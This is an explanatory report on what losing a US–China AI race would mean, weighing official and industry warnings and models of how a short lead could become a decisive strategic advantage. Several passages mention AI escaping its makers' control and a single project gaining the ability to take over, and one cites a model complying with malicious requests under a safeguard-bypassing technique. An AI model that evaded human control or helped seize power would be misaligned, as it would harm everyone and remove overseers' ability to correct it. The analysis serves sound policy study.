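# What Losing an AI Race Would Mean: The Claimed Consequences and the Evidence

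## What an AI race is and what counts as losing

The AI race is the competition to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Politicians and journalists use the phrase for two concurrent contests. One is between the United States and China, which compete through research plans, trade controls, military programmes and diplomacy. The other is between companies, which compete for customers, researchers and the top places on performance rankings. These companies include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in China.

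A company can fall behind in the race between companies while its country keeps the lead in the race between countries. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google, but the lead stayed in the United States. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), cites this episode to show how fast knowledge leaks. A warning that America must not lose is about the race between countries, even when it comes from a company.

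The racers' goals are less clear than their identities. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars in pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and are not aiming at AGI (Chan, 2026). His article *China is running multiple AI races*, published a month earlier, describes Chinese firms as competing over efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into the physical world. If Chan is right, each country could be ahead in the contest it cares about more. But the difference has limits, since the Chinese government's plans also call for world leadership in AI.

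### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 dialogue

China's central government, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets out to build a "first-mover advantage". It wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also wanted the core AI industry to grow from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030. The Council listed China's weaknesses too, including high-end chips.

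The United States put pressure on China through chips when the Commerce Department announced export controls on 7 October 2022. The controls covered advanced computing chips, parts for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. They also barred Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a licence. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, officials gave China's weapons development, faster military decisions and human rights abuses as their reasons. One official, Thea Rozman Kendler, pointed to China's ambition to lead in AI by 2030.

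In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan's introduction, signed by three officials, predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won.

Fourteen months later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. In the official texts that ChinaTechNews.com (2026) quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the American version uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's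 preferred term, while the Chinese version uses "AI".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the chip rules again, extending them to data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the competition.

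### Terms

Much of the argument about leads in AI borrows from the history of general-purpose technologies. These technologies keep improving, and most of the economy comes to use them. The steam engine is the standard example. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) adds that when such a technology improves, research in the industries that use it also becomes more productive.

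Diffusion is the spread of a technology from where it was first made to other firms, sectors and countries. It can be slow even inside one country. *General purpose technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the electrification of the American economy from 1894 to 1930. The adoption lag is a narrower measure, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. The Soviet lag for the atomic bomb was four years, since the United States tested one in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. Intensity of use is how widely and heavily a country uses a technology once it has arrived. Intensity was low in American health care in 2025, for example, when AI tools were on sale but the White House counted the sector among the slowest to take them up.

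A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. OpenAI's o1 was one in September 2024, when it became the company's first "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama is an open-weight model, and DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on it.

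Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. Governments can restrict it because chips are physical goods. As of November 2026, the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under an American licence. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is much harder to stop at a border. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

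Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. In a simple case, a model writes the code for training the next model. One of the main disagreements about the race is how far this process can go and whether it would favour whoever started first.

### The five proposed consequences

People who warn against losing the race often don't say what losing means. When they do, they usually mean one or more of five things.

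One claimed consequence of losing an AI race is that the rival gains a military advantage. The country ahead in AI would find targets and plan operations faster, have better autonomous weapons, and launch more effective cyberattacks. The country behind would be more likely to lose a war and might have to back down in a crisis to avoid one.

Another is locked-in standards. The rest of the world would build on the winner's chips, software and technical rules, and the loser would have to accept them. Lock-in means that switching away from a standard or supplier costs too much even when a better one exists. For example, a company that has written all its software for one maker's chips would have to rewrite it to buy another's.

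The loser of an AI race would miss out on economic rents, which are profits above what competition would allow. Companies earn them when rivals cannot supply the same thing, as with a drug still under patent. The winner's companies would collect these profits on AI from customers everywhere, and the loser would pay them and forgo the tax revenue and investment that come with such profits.

One claimed consequence of losing is that the winner would impose its values on other countries. The country that makes the AI systems would decide which opinions they favour and which subjects they avoid, and users elsewhere would absorb those choices. In some versions of the claim, the winner would also export surveillance technology to governments that want to watch their citizens.

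The largest claim is that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who traces the term to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the phrase "complete world domination". Wang describes two routes to it. An AI far beyond human ability could cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or it could keep improving itself until nobody could match its owner's science. To dominate a nuclear power, the holder would also have to overcome that rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, which missile submarines hidden at sea are meant to preserve.

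### Three meanings of losing

Losing can mean being some months behind at the frontier, so that a rival's best model can do things a country's own best model cannot do yet but soon will. China was losing in this sense for the four months between OpenAI's release of o1 and DeepSeek's release of R1. A country could stay this far behind for decades and still get every capability a few months after its rival.

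Losing an AI race can also mean using AI less than the rival does. A country with the best models would be losing in this sense if its factories, hospitals and ministries made little use of them. In 2025 the White House wrote that slow adoption was holding back AI's benefits more than any shortage of models or tools. A country with no frontier model of its own can still use AI widely by downloading a good open-weight model. Wang prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which for the United States would mean building more power plants, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use the technology.

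Losing could also mean permanent domination, in which the rival can dictate terms and the country behind cannot recover. Arbel and Tokson argue that a military race can end this way only if the winner uses its lead to conquer the other side, destroy its capacity for AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. Otherwise, they see no finish line. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten essay written before GPT-5 existed, describes how domination could happen without an attack. If recursive self-improvement were fast enough, a country that was six months behind one evening could face a rival with fusion power and starships the next morning. Alexander doubted that this would happen while compute was the limiting resource, but accepted that if it did, the country behind would have lost a race. He thought the AI probably would not do what its makers wanted, but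 that if it did, it would create so much wealth that it would matter little which government or company controlled it, as long as the person in charge was not a sadist.

Outside that case, Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber than the nuclear bomb. When the United States had stealth aircraft, its enemies had slightly worse planes, but when it had nuclear weapons, they had nothing comparable, because nuclear weapons have no slightly worse substitute. A country two years behind in AI would still have models, though weaker ones.

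Warnings about losing an AI race are weakest when they combine the likelihood of being a few months behind, which is common and easy to document, with the stakes of permanent domination, which would be a catastrophe but has to be argued for. Anyone making that argument has to explain how a short lead would become permanent.

### Five questions to put to a slogan

Anyone who hears that a country is winning or losing can ask:

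1. In what is there a lead? Chips, models, data centres, everyday use and weapons can each have a different leader.
2. How large is it? An answer needs a unit, such as months, market share or the number of tasks a system can complete.
3. How long does it last? The answer depends on what the lead rests on and how easily others can copy it.
4. What power does it convert into? A better model has to change the outcome of a war, a negotiation or a market before it counts as power.
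5. What can the country behind do about it? It may be able to copy, buy, steal, find a substitute, retaliate or negotiate.

The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race* opens with a remark by Trump: "We are leading China by a lot." He doesn't say what the US is leading in, and the size of the lead depends heavily on that. Bessent said in November 2026 that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in chips, which is compatible with what Wang wrote in late 2025, that China was behind in models, "but not by years".

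The two leads also may not last equally long. Arbel and Tokson point out that a few countries have kept their advantage in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, for decades. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and engineers' unwritten know-how. Advances in AI models spread through published papers, paid access to the models and researchers who change employers, so Arbel and Tokson expect them to spread much faster.

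The benefit of the lead is harder to determine, and it depends on historical circumstances as well as the technology. Roggeveen observes that who built the atomic bomb first would have mattered a great deal during the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second, third or fourth mattered during the Cold War. Trump's remark could describe either situation.

China is already responding to being behind. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they may legally buy because they are trying to build their own. Others have rented compute in data centres abroad, which the American rules of November 2026 are meant to curtail.

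## What governments, companies and scholars say losing would bring

A warning about losing the AI race is evidence of what the speaker believes or wants an audience to believe. It is evidence about the race itself only if the speaker also explains how being behind would lead to harm, because other people can test that explanation. Most of the well-known warnings since 2025 come from American officials and executives. American companies had the best models at the time, so these warnings are forecasts of what would happen if China caught up or took the lead.

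### Warnings from Washington

The American AI Action Plan's sentence about the largest AI ecosystem covers three of the five proposed consequences (standards, economic gains and military power), but it doesn't explain why whoever has the largest ecosystem would set standards, or how much larger it would have to be. The historian Hal Brands (2025) addressed the first point in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, arguing from history that countries that lead in the main technologies of a period tend to write its rules.

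Other American politicians have named a consequence of losing without explaining how it would come about. Arbel and Tokson collected several examples. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, warned that a country behind on AI would also fall behind in the economy, the military, science and education. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth concluded that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning imperfect success at making AI systems do what people intend. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that the country could not accept a future in which Beijing dominated AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war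 heats up*. He reasoned that AI is already changing war, government and business, which explains why AI matters but not what Beijing would do with its dominance.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than any of them. On 8 September 2026, at an event held by the right-wing news site Breitbart, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Sina Finance's Chinese-language report *美财长急了* (2026) adds that he said America would have no "day after tomorrow", and that neither a $1.5 trillion defence budget nor a missile shield could protect it. His mention of defence suggests a military consequence, but in the reported remarks he does not explain how a better Chinese model would leave the United States defenceless. Sina Finance relayed one interpretation of his motive, that he was answering Americans who object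 to large data centres near their homes. Trump had warned a month earlier that their opposition could make the country lose its lead.

Bessent's other remarks in 2026 make it hard to take his September ones literally. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, but the reason reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) was about bargaining: Beijing was willing to discuss AI because America was ahead. In early October he answered calls for regulation by criticising AI "alarmism", according to *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that by November he was promoting the new dialogue with Beijing, in which the two governments would share testing methods. Someone who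 thought only the lead mattered would probably not share testing methods with the rival.

American administrations have also disagreed about what losing means. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the change. Key officials under Joe Biden came to fear that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they tried to slow China down by restricting its supply of chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. David Sacks, while he was the White House "AI czar", said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, selling American chips abroad helps to win the race, and Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recounts that in May 2025 he cited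 the need to win the race when he defended selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

### Warnings from the defence and AI industries

In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column of 17 September, Thiessen (2026) quoted Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, an American defence company that makes autonomous systems, to argue against freezing AI development. Thiessen wrote that the United States could always close a missile gap in the Cold War by building missiles faster. According to Brose, AI can improve so fast that a country that falls behind will never catch up, because the leader's better models build better successors. Brose called the consequences "arguably" unlike anything seen before. Thiessen was less careful, and wrote that the severity of the danger should be clear to everyone.

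Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, took the opposite lesson from Cold War missiles. The missile gap was the false American belief, in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. Vagle thinks that people who expect China to win if America slows down are misjudging Beijing's capabilities too.

That argument about slowing down was a response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and safety work could not keep up. He wanted to keep the American lead, so democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could overtake them. Amodei warned that those projects might fail to control what they built, and that if they did control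 it, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard (2026), who quotes this passage in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the argument has steps missing. To turn a better model into drones, a country still has to get the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the aircraft to the battlefield, and the country with the best model may not be the best at those things. Bauschard's example of a gap that would matter is a Chinese system able to attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. He also accuses Amodei of warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming that it would obey its owners in Chinese hands. This is unfair, because the passage begins with the possibility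 that the Chinese projects fail at alignment. It is harder to dismiss his worry that Beijing might act first, against Taiwan or the American AI effort, if it believed that America was about to gain a permanent advantage. An overwhelming lead could then cause the war that its supporters hope it will deter.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The most detailed public account of losing is Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. Anthropic expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028, and treats computing power as the main factor in who gets it. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs stay close anyway because they smuggle chips, rent them in data centres abroad and train their own models on the outputs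 of American ones. The paper's two scenarios differ mainly in whether American policymakers stop these practices.

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American lab releases a much stronger model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell only to a small group of autocracies, while most of the world economy runs on American AI. The United States uses its position to get better terms from Beijing on AI governance and trade, and allies join it because its lead makes it an attractive partner.

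In the second scenario policymakers leave the gaps open or loosen the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Three harms follow:

- **Cyber access.** Chinese military hackers get further into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and could disrupt it. Democracies have no security advantage from AI although they built it first.
- **Faster adoption.** Beijing pushes AI into the economy and the armed forces more quickly than democracies do. Its slightly weaker models then achieve more, and the balance of power moves towards China.
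- **Cheap infrastructure abroad.** Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries. They use older chips, which China can spare because it meets its own needs with American ones, and they run models that are cheaper and good enough. Beijing gains influence over the countries that depend on them.

In Anthropic's detailed scenario for 2028, America loses even though Chinese companies never catch up. The gap between the two sides' models is about the same as in May 2026, when Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". Models on both sides can do more by 2028, so the scenario depends on a few months mattering more as AI improves. The summary at the top of the paper is much more alarming. In it, Chinese companies catch up with and even overtake America, authoritarian governments shape the rules, and Anthropic calls the result an "authoritarian triumph".

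Anthropic's best evidence that a few months can matter is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. A short lead could plausibly cause this harm, because the first owner can attack before others have repaired their software. The harm would be limited, though, because defenders can start repairs once they have a similar model.

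Two more of Anthropic's arguments are about what kind of government leads in AI. The first is that surveillance and repression have always been limited by the need for people to carry them out, and powerful AI may remove that limit. Anthropic points to the facial recognition and biometric data that Chinese security agencies already use in Xinjiang, and to China's export of such tools. The second is that a regime could deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years". The history of weapons can help test this claim, just as statistics on diffusion can test the claim about adoption.

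Anthropic's remaining argument is about safety, which is not one of the five usual consequences. The company argues that when two countries are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he expected this because, if neither side is ahead, AI's economic and military value makes it rational for both to keep going. As evidence, Anthropic cites figures on Chinese labs. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, against 8% for American models. Those figures suggest that Chinese labs are less careful, but they don't show that a larger lead over China would make American labs more careful, and American labs would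 still be racing one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames that commercial contest for much of the danger.

Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI. The chip rules of November 2026 met part of the first request.

### Warnings and plans in China

Chinese writers warn about losing too. In July 2026 Huang Ping, a public policy academic at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, described AI as a "knockout game" with the United States. *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’* (Zhou, 2026) reports his view that China risked losing its technological sovereignty and national security, and that its decline could even weaken its position on Taiwan. He feared that costly, closed American models would dominate the market. He proposed backing open-source AI and moving basic research from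 state universities, where bureaucratic targets stifle it, to leading companies. His fear resembles the American one that Chinese standards will become locked in. Like American speakers, Huang is also using the race to argue for reforms at home.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, fears what would happen if Anthropic controlled the best AI forever. In a blog post that Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he expected that a few companies would then hold most of the resources and nearly everyone else would make do with feeble AI. The other future he imagined was one in which AI raises everyone's standard of living. He also expected AI to match him soon at his own speciality, writing highly efficient low-level code. He kept working, which he called joining "the cruel arms race", because he thought other companies would build the models anyway.

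It is less clear that the Chinese government sees the kind of race Washington describes. The 2017 plan called for a first-mover advantage, and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI. But Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive national strategy, which focuses on using AI across industry. China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all general-purpose technologies. The state has not gathered the country's compute in one place, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

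Some evidence does suggest that China is racing to build AGI. Anthropic cites Chinese military strategists who see AI as the way to catch up with and then surpass the American armed forces, and tens of billions of dollars in state spending on AI and chips. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. The government could also have secret plans, though it would find it hard to hide a huge concentration of chips. On balance, Beijing is competing for leadership in AI, but there is little sign that it is racing to build a single decisive system. This weakens the warnings about China reaching AGI first. It has much less effect on the warnings about drones, hacking and cheap data centres, since China could get all of those from ordinary progress.

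### The claims compared

| Speaker | Date | Consequence of losing | Mechanism | Timescale | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Action Plan | July 2025 | The rival sets standards and gains economic and military benefits | The largest ecosystem decides | None | Partly, by counting who uses whose chips, models and standards |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Near-parity, with Chinese cyber access, faster adoption and cheap infrastructure abroad | Chip loopholes and distillation | By 2028 | Mostly, by measuring the gap, adoption and data centres in 2028 |
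| Huang Ping, in Zhou | July 2026 | China loses technological sovereignty and security, and leverage over Taiwan | Closed American models dominate the market | None | Partly, by measuring Chinese dependence on American models |
| Scott Bessent, in Gonzalez | September 2026 | Nothing else matters | None | None | No |
| Amodei | September 2026 | China dominates democracies militarily, or loses control of its AI | AI-driven weapons such as drones | None | Partly, since wars and war games test the weapons but not the domination |
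| Chris Brose, in Thiessen | September 2026 | The country behind never catches up | Better AI builds better AI | Permanent, with no starting date | Partly, by watching whether gaps grow as AI does more research |
| Liu Shengyu, in Zhang | September 2026 | A few companies hold most resources and the best AI | One company keeps control of the most advanced AI | "Forever" | Partly, by tracking who can use the best models and at what price |

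The mildest claims are also the easiest to check. Anthropic described losing as near-parity, gave a date, and named things that people can count. Bessent described the end of everything that matters, without giving anything to measure.

### Who gains from the warnings

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell about how technology companies have used the story of a race. Their earliest example is from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting American work on facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the American military, pressed for a larger Pentagon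 AI budget to counter China, and both won large contracts in those years. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments to the government on the Action Plan, including to argue for looser copyright limits on training data.

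In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. The warning failed when it was tested, and one official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its proposals, which would protect its models from distillation and help American companies sell abroad. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made a similar accusation and quoted a Chinese expert who called Amodei's claims "groundless", but Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, which wants the chip controls lifted. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it "does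 not matter" which country gets there first, according to the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*. He has lobbied to sell more chips to China. Transformer's article discloses that the publication depends mainly on funding from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funded two research centres whose staff and ideas shaped Biden's chip controls.

Most people who make claims about losing an AI race have an interest in the matter, so ignoring all of them would leave very few sources. An interest is a reason to ask for evidence, and it explains why the public hears some claims so often, but the claims can still be true. Brose's argument about self-improving AI would be just as good or bad if someone with no stake had made it. Claims that hurt the speaker's own side deserve somewhat more trust. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January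 2026 Amodei described authoritarian governments with powerful AI as terrifying, then named AI companies themselves as the next danger, while admitting that this was awkward for the head of one to say.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing in it could make it real. There is a little evidence of this. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant there complained that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

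### Whether the race has a finish line

Arbel and Tokson object that "race" implies a finish line, like the flag on the Moon that ended the space race, and that competition in AI doesn't have one. They think an American lead is worth having, as it is in any other global industry, but they reject using the finish line to set aside ordinary regulation. Governments weigh costs against benefits for prescription drugs, cars and coal plants, and Arbel and Tokson see no reason to treat AI differently. They add that if officials really mean to win by permanently disabling China, the public should get to debate that plan openly.

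In the paper that sets out the two scenarios, Anthropic acknowledges that calling the competition a race can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and describes an ongoing contest for advantage instead. But it still writes with much of the urgency that a finish line would justify. It calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI and warns that the chance to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months may not last. An ongoing contest would have such a deadline only if early leads tend to grow. Anthropic believes they do, because labs with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms.

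The objection most weakens the Action Plan's comparison with the space race and the wider habit of treating AI as winner-takes-all, which Klaassen and McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, attribute to Western leaders in general. It doesn't weaken Brose's warning, because a race can go on forever and still have a point after which the runner behind can't catch up. Arbel and Tokson recognise this. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up, but they accept that recursive self-improvement could produce a durable lead if its returns were exponential.

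## Models of a lead that rivals cannot close

For more than a decade, writers on AI have tried to work out how a lead of a few months could become one that no rival can close.

### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage", thought that a lead of months might be enough to gain one. According to a 2020 blog summary of the book, he reasoned that a machine far more intelligent than people could use those months to stop competing projects. He expected machine intelligence to grow exponentially after a crossover point, when the system does most of the work of improving itself. The leading project could then gain a decisive advantage even if AI did not advance especially fast from human-level to far superhuman.

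Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to countries in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He claimed that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world is therefore at stake (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes his mechanism, in which data centres full of automated researchers improve their own algorithms until they can solve robotics, drone warfare and everything else.

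Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing. They think losing would be much less frightening if the second assumption were false, because other countries could resist the winner together and might catch up in time.

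A decisive advantage might not need a sudden jump. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from a forecast by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo argues that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships had arrived. If progress ran ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be equivalent to a thirty-year lead. He estimates at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over. The comparison assumes that turning research into ships and aircraft would speed up as much as research itself, but factories may not speed up that much.

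### A follower six months behind

A simple model makes Kokotajlo's point precise. Let A stand for the capability of a country's best AI, and suppose that the speed of improvement depends only on how capable the AI already is:

A′ = f(A)

Here A′ is the rate at which capability A rises, and f is any rule that gives this rate for each level of capability. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses this equation to study recursive self-improvement. Suppose also that the leader and the follower improve by the same rule, and that the follower started later.

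Time is distance divided by speed, so an AI takes a time of dA / f(A) to climb a small step dA. Adding up the steps from the follower's level, F, to the leader's level, L, gives the time the follower needs to get to where the leader is now:

lag = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from F to L

This lag never changes, because each day the leader adds one day's climb to the top of the interval and the follower removes one day's climb from the bottom. A follower who is six months behind today will be six months behind in ten years, whatever f is.

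Even if the follower stays six months behind, the ratio of their capabilities can grow, because it depends on how much an AI improves in six months. If capability grows sixfold a year, half a year's growth is the square root of six, so the leader is about 2.4 times as capable as the follower. If AI then speeds up research until progress runs ten times faster, six months bring five years' worth of progress at the old rate, and the ratio becomes 6 to the power 5, or 7,776. These numbers are illustrative, and a different growth rate would give very different ones.

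The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's also depends on how capability grows. If capability rises by the same amount every year, a fixed head start gives a ratio that falls towards one. If capability A follows the rule A′ = kA², where k is a constant, it grows without limit as a definite date approaches. A leader with a six-month lead is then twice as capable as the follower six months before the leader's date, seven times as capable one month before, and 27 times as capable one week before. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI system would end up dominant, starts from a similar comparison between how fast the first powerful system gains power and how long the second takes to appear.

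A ratio of 7,776 doesn't mean 7,776 times the power. Ord points out that researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence, and that the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. Chess ratings, for example, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. On a logarithmic scale the lead in the example grows only tenfold, from half a year's progress at the old pace to five years' progress. The lag in time doesn't depend on the scale. The military value of a lead of five years' progress would depend on the weapons, including the follower's second-strike capability.

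### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The leader might not need a war. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies the same mathematics to whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), and presents the argument as tentative.

Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought argues that once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so growth speeds up. Its charts use the rule from the last example, with output Y growing as Y′ = kY². Under that rule, a country's output becomes infinite at a finite date. A country that starts with twice its rival's output has three times as much when it is halfway to that date, and 51 times as much when 2% of the time is left. The smaller country follows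 the same path at a fixed delay. No real economy would reach infinite output, but the larger one could produce more than 99% of world output long before growth slowed.

Trade is the first difficulty. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the other countries traded with one another, they would grow faster than it could alone. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks this is plausible, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half. Cutting off trade would also reduce the leader's own output, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. In Forethought's example, everyone's output falls to a third, which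 the leader might accept if its economy were about to start doubling every year.

Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. Other countries can imitate the technology that a leader has to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The best uses of American AI would also often be abroad. If an American system taught German workers to build robots in German factories, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that American companies were competing to make, which would make America poorer in the short run. Forethought concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized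 power might also try, since its AI systems could run the government and block trade on its orders.

A country could also gain by taking resources that nobody owns, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought is unsure whether a modest lead on Earth would let one country take most of the resources in space. If it would not, those resources could help a country stay dominant but not become dominant.

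### Copying, compute and diminishing returns

The lag model leaves out copying, and adding it changes the result more than anything else does. A follower that can copy whatever the leader has built will never be further behind than the time copying takes. With sixfold yearly growth, the ratio of leader to follower is then at most:

| Time it takes to copy | Ratio at the ordinary pace | Ratio when progress runs ten times faster |
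|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.4 | 7,776 |
| Three months | 1.6 | 88 |
| One month | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| One week | 1.04 | 1.4 |

If copying also became ten times faster, a six-month delay would shrink to about 18 days and the ratio would go back to 2.4. So the disagreement about decisive advantage is largely about whether copying would keep pace with research.

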